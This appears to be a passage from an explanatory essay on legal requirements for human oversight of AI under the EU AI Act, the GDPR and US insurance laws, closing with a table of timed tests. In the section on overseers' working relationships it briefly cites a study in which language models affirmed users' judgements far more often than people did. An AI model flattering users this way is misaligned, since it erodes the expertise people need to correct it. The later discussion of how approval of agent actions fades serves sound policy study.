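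Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants and assigns a loan officer to oversee it. Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable her to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected results. If it was trained on few self-employed people, she needs to know that before she sees their scores.
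- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. She should know, for example, whether a score of 5 means a 5% chance of default or a place among the riskiest 5% of applicants.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

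Point (b) is the weakest of these, because a provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think a warning would greatly raise the share of errors she catches.

Point (e) can require more than a way to switch the system off. A loan-scoring system can stop at any time because the applications can wait, but software that controls the pressure in a gas network can't, so its provider has to work out what a safe halt is.

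Of the four conditions for a successful intervention, point (a) covers noticing, points (b) and (c) cover judging, and points (d) and (e) cover the means to stop the system. None of the five points mentions time. Suppose the gas software makes a mistake that will burst a pipe six minutes after an alarm sounds. The operators understand the software, read the alarm correctly and have a working stop button, but they need nine minutes to diagnose the problem and press the button. The pipe bursts even though they have all five abilities. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system. That seems right, but the provider can't learn from the article how much time is enough.

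### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people in a crowd by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match may be less likely to question it. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph.

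The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system to search recorded material for a suspect must also request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They don't need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may never take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone. Police can arrest someone well before the 48 hours are up, so the ban on relying on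 the output alone does more than the deadline to prevent a wrongful arrest.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The bank can't satisfy this by naming a junior employee who isn't allowed to contradict the score. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

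Companies tend to treat the appointment as paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that this is enough. But the chart doesn't show whether the person it names has two minutes or two hours for each case, or what happened the last time somebody overrode the system.

Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with any AI system knew enough about AI. Since the 2026 amendments, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The separate duty to train the people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

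### When the duties apply

No company has to comply with these oversight duties yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the Annex III purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law that postponed the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, days before the original August deadline.

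The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states not setting up national authorities in time. It also clarifies a grace period, under which a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A loan-scoring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach new customers in 2029 without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

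This gives providers a reason to release a product early and then avoid redesigning it, even if the redesign would make it easier to oversee. Software usually changes often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

There is still little official advice on how to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk but, as datalawgy points out in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, don't explain how to meet the requirements. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission plans separate guidelines on those requirements for 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14.

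The technical standards may matter more than any of these. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. If the standard for oversight is a checklist, a provider that completes it will be presumed to comply whether or not anyone has caught an error with its system.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

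The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to many of the same decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who suggests that companies take cues from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

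European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company cannot use the word "solely" to avoid the law by having an employee click "confirm" under each result. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

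The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied scores and the banks decided whether to lend.

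The referring court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA could say that it didn't decide, and the bank, which did, usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

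The ruling makes it harder to present an automated decision as a person's, but human review is still difficult to assess when the score is nearly always right. Suppose two loan officers each agree with such a score 98% of the time. One reads every file carefully and finds that the score is usually correct, while the other never opens the files. The bank draws strongly on the score in both cases, and its records may look identical. To tell whether the review is real, a court needs to see what each officer does when the score is wrong.

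In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

### Two American laws on insurance denials

Some American states have written narrower rules that specify who must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must decide whether the treatment is necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

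Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

These laws respond to a real problem that predates modern AI. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a program to flag claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and that its doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine tests and that patients had already received the care.

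A physician officially made each of those decisions, so a law that required only a physician's signature would have changed nothing. California's law matters because it requires the physician to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law doesn't set a minimum time, so an insurer could more plausibly claim to comply by having its doctors spend 30 seconds on a summary that the software wrote.

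### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan's School of Information thinks that most such laws are based on a mistake. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials be able to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human input.

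Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. The policies assume that an official can tell when an algorithm is wrong and will then overrule it. In the studies he reviews, people often defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and misjudge its quality, and explanations don't reliably help.

His second objection is that the policies can do harm even if officials try their best. An agency that would hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm may feel safe doing so because a person makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing, although the company that sold the tool kept its method secret. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to disagree with the score, and required a written warning about the score's limits. That discretion helped make the tool acceptable,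 but it adds little protection if judges can't tell which scores are wrong. It also makes judges responsible for the tool's errors, much like the people in Elish's crumple zones.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify doing so and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, for instance from experiments with the people who would do the job. The public would then review both justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency without evidence couldn't count on its overseers, just as a nuclear plant can't count on a worker to close a valve until it has shown that the worker can do it.

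One reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. The call workers in Allegheny County caught some false scores, and they had their own information and the time to use it. Gaube and colleagues try to define such conditions. In their framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or people and the system together do better than either alone. The framework offers a way to meet Green's demand more than it rebuts him, since an agency would have to measure whether harm fell.

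Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it doesn't rely on overseers alone. It has separate requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those are met. That is a good answer if a provider first makes the system as safe as it can, but not if it leaves a known fault in place and lists the loan officer as the remedy.

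Banks agrees that oversight is unreliable but looks for the solution in working relationships. Professionals who get confident answers from a machine may stop asking their colleagues, and then lose some of the expertise they need to correct the machine. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. If Banks is right, an experiment before deployment could overstate how well oversight works, because the system would not yet have changed the participants' habits.

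The most practical objection to Green's plan is that a small town can't run a trial for every piece of software. While it waits, its officials keep making decisions that nobody has tested either. If those officials are worse than the algorithm, the delay harms people. The burden of proof should therefore be heaviest where a wrong decision can't be undone, and any evaluation should compare the algorithm with the existing process.

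### Should the law require approval of every action?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it would be premature for a law to prescribe how people supervise AI agents. It said that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should look instead at whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

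In Anthropic's data on how customers used its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

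These data show that people stop approving every action, not that it is safe to stop. Anthropic published stronger evidence in August, when its paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The company has a commercial interest, because it sells agents that are worth more the longer they can run alone. Its August announcement promotes the automated check as making its models "more practical to leave running for hours" (Anthropic). This interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

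The argument against requiring approval of every action is strongest for long chains of small steps, such as writing software. Anthropic notes that in other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. An insurer's denial of surgery is a single serious decision about one patient, so it makes sense to require a physician for it, even if requiring one for each database query the software makes along the way would be pointless. Anthropic's advice doesn't conflict with Article 14, which doesn't require approval of every action either.

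People who want binding rules worry that companies won't keep an overseer unless they are forced to. Uber halved the crew of its test cars before the crash in Tempe, and Australia's government removed compliance officers from Robodebt to recover more money. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that companies need someone who can override the system but tend to penalise the person who does. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

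A simple rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a physician signed each denial, but if a law requires only that staff be able to intervene, a company can nearly always claim that they were. The weakness of the simple rule is that a signature doesn't show whether the physician would have caught an error. A law could avoid both problems by letting the company decide how to organize supervision and requiring it to demonstrate that its overseers catch errors in time.

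### Which duties could a timed demonstration test?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* considers options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A timed demonstration, like those at nuclear plants, is closer to such a trial. The table applies this kind of demonstration to each of the duties above.

| Duty | Testable? | What the demonstration would measure |
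|---|---|---|
| Detect malfunctions (AI Act, 14(4)(a)) | Yes | Time from a planted fault to the overseer's report |
| Remain aware of automation bias (14(4)(b)) | Indirectly | Share of planted wrong outputs that overseers accept |
| Interpret the output (14(4)(c)) | Yes | Correct readings of cases with known answers |
| Override the output (14(4)(d)) | Yes | Time until the overseer's decision takes effect |
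| Stop the system safely (14(4)(e)) | Yes | Time from the cue to a confirmed safe state |
| Two separate checks of a match (14(5)) | Yes | Share of planted false matches that both people confirm |
| Competence, training, authority and support (26(2)) | Partly | Results with the usual staff on an ordinary working day |
| More than a token human decision (GDPR, 22) | Partly | How often staff correct planted wrong scores |
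| Physician considers the patient's history (California) | Partly | How often physicians reverse planted wrong denials |
| Independent medical judgement (Arizona) | Partly | Whether decisions change when only the software's advice does |

The test for Article 22 would distinguish between the two loan officers who both agree with the score 98% of the time. If the bank gives each of them 20 files with wrong scores, the officer who reads the files should correct many more than the other. The bank would have to use invented applicants or withhold the results so that nobody loses a real loan.

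Authority is harder to test, because an overseer may press the stop button promptly in a drill knowing nobody will blame her for it. An inspector would learn more by checking the logs for how often staff have overridden the system in real use and what their managers did afterwards.

Each test also needs a pass mark, and none of these laws sets one. For the gas network, the pass mark follows from the physics, since operators have to finish within six minutes and should have time to spare. No similar limit determines how many wrong scores a loan officer may miss, so somebody has to decide how many wrongly refused loans are acceptable. The people who write the EU's standards have until December 2027, when the first duties apply, to decide this.

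A demonstration can't test everything Article 22 requires, either. A regulator can time how long a rejected applicant waits to reach someone with the power to change the decision. It can also submit an invented appeal that gives a good reason and see whether the decision changes. But a court would still have to decide whether the official gave a real applicant a fair hearing.
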